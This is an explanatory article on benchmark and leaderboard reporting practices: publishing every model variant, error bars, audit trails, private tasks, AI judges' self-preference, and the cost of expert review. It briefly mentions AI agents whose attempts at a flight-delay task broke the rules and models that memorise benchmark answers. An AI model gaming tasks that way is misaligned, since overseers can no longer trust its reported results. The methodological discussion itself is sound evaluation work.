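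Three runs can still be useful to a team that only wants a good result. On the flight-delay task, three runs couldn't show which agent was better, but discarding the attempts that broke the rules and keeping the best of the rest usually produced a better program.

### What leaderboard operators could publish

A leaderboard operator could remove most of the advantage of private testing by publishing the score of every variant a company submits, as Singh and colleagues asked Arena to do. Readers could then see whether a high score was the best of two variants or the best of thirty. Companies would object that this reveals unfinished products, so the operator could give variants code names and delay publication until the company releases a model.

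Arena already releases some of its votes. Releasing them all would make manipulation easier to find, but it might also give developers more prompts to train on. A record without the prompts would be enough for most checks if it listed which models were compared, which one won, the date, the language and the type of task.

Publishing results by type of voter would help readers judge whether a ranking applies to them. Arena already publishes rankings by subject, but a judge and a tenant may want very different answers to a legal question. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, complain that readers can't tell how educated the voters are or what groups they belong to. A few optional questions after each vote would provide some of this information, though people who answer them may differ from those who don't.

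### Error bars and audit trails

Miller, who works at Anthropic, wants developers to report the standard error and the number of questions with every score, and to publish the paired differences between models. A made-up example shows why. The model "Galleon" beats "Dreadnought" by 2.5 points on a mathematics test, but loses by 3.1 points on a programming test and by 2.7 on a multilingual one. After allowing for margins of error, only Galleon's win on the mathematics test, which has 5,000 questions, is statistically significant, even though Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three tests.

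Few researchers follow this advice. A survey that Arawjo cites found that only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks report any statistics. Proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, call for confidence intervals and for measures to reduce AI judges' errors. Arawjo objects that such guidelines often don't explain which methods to use.

Error bars don't reveal faulty tests or memorised answers. Ganhotra therefore proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail", a rule that would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. With each score, the publisher would explain how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, what the publisher did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for those.

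The second score could be the most useful part. Suppose two models each solve 400 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and auditors find 82 tasks with unfair tests. Model A passed 40 of these and model B only 10. Both score 80% overall, but on the 418 sound tasks, A scores 86% and B scores 93%. The overall score doesn't show B's lead, and A's success on unfair tasks suggests that it may have memorised some answers.

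Auditors can disagree about which tasks are unfair, as they did over SWE-bench Verified, so it is important to publish a verdict and a reason for each task. Others can then remove only the tasks they agree are faulty. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* adds two useful items to Ganhotra's list: the time and computing used to produce a result, and the risks that the benchmark doesn't measure.

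The table shows how far such practices have spread by late 2026.

| Practice | Who follows it | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margins of error | Arena, for every model's score | Any statistics in most benchmark papers |
| Full configuration | ARC Prize, which gives harness, effort and cost for GPT-6 Astra | The harness on ARC Prize's own *Results* page |
| Outside replication | The Center for AI Safety, for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro | Any way to check OpenAI's Expert-SWE or Cursor's CursorBench |
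| Scores on audited tasks | The revised SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's verdicts on individual tasks |
| Results for every variant | Arena, but only for models that are already public | Scores of variants that companies tested in private and never released |

Leaderboards and independent testers provide most of the good examples. Developers have begun to mention memorisation in footnotes, but they still print the affected scores as headline figures. Customers may have more influence over this practice than researchers do. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs that found benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model, so these buyers could ask for an audit trail before signing a contract.

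### Private tasks and the companies that keep them

Public tasks are easy to check, but models can easily memorise them. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older programming benchmarks. Models did much better on the tasks that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. The tasks that most resembled the training data may also have been easier, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

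Private tasks avoid this problem, but outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them. Bansal and Maini are particularly concerned about companies that both sell training data and rank models. Their main example is Scale AI, one of the companies behind the revised SWE-Bench Pro. It listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. They do not accuse it of favouring anyone. But if the same experts write training data for one model and later grade it against others, they may prefer its answers only because the model learned their style.

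Bansal and Maini tested this idea with AI models in place of the experts. They trained one copy of a small model on answers by GPT-4o and another on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on about 800 prompts. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that same copy 49.3% of the time. On Arena's scale, 60.9% is a lead of about 77 points and 49.3% is nearly a tie.

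The experiment shows that the choice of judge matters, but not that both judges were biased. Bansal and Maini report a self-preference of 10.5% for Claude and 12.9% for GPT-4o, but both figures come from the same gap of 93 verdicts between the two judges. Either judge's preference for its own style could explain the whole gap. Verdicts from people with no connection to either model could have shown whether both judges were biased.

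Bansal and Maini want private evaluators to publish a statement of their financial ties to developers. This would take little effort and would help readers see where to be careful, although it wouldn't expose a bad test. A stronger safeguard would be for evaluators to let an independent auditor inspect the private tasks, and to publish the tasks after retiring them. Outsiders could then check old scores, and developers would gain nothing by memorising the answers.

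A small team's own tasks have some of the same strengths and weaknesses. Developers are unlikely to have trained on a company's internal bug reports, but readers can't inspect those reports. The tasks also become less private with use, because running a model through its developer's service sends them to that developer. The contract may forbid training on them, but the team can't easily verify that the developer complies.

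### What experts cost, and who else can use the result

Expert reviewers can make a good benchmark expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or almost $4,000 per contract. Checking an existing benchmark also takes a lot of work. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspicious task in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, for a total of 1,430 reviews.

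AI agents can do part of this work. In OpenAI's audit, the human reviewers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. A sensible compromise is to have agents flag suspicious tasks and experts decide the doubtful ones. The experts should also check a random sample of the tasks the agents passed, to find out what the agents missed.

Even a careful test may not help another team much. In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, the preferred model depended on whether the imagined user was a beginner or an experienced developer. A company with old code and strict conventions can't assume that a start-up's favourite model will suit it.

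Results can also fail to carry over within the same team. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's agents improved their program using flights from 2005 and 2006. On flights from 2007, the finished programs' improvement over the original was only about a third as large. Microsoft recommends repeating a comparison whenever the model, the harness or the team's own tools change, which is practical only if the team has automated most of the test.

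A team publishing its results should describe the work its tasks came from and, where confidentiality allows, include the answers as well as the scores. Readers with different needs can then regrade the answers by their own criteria. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published every program their agents delivered, so someone who cares more about readable code than accurate predictions could regrade those programs without paying for new runs.
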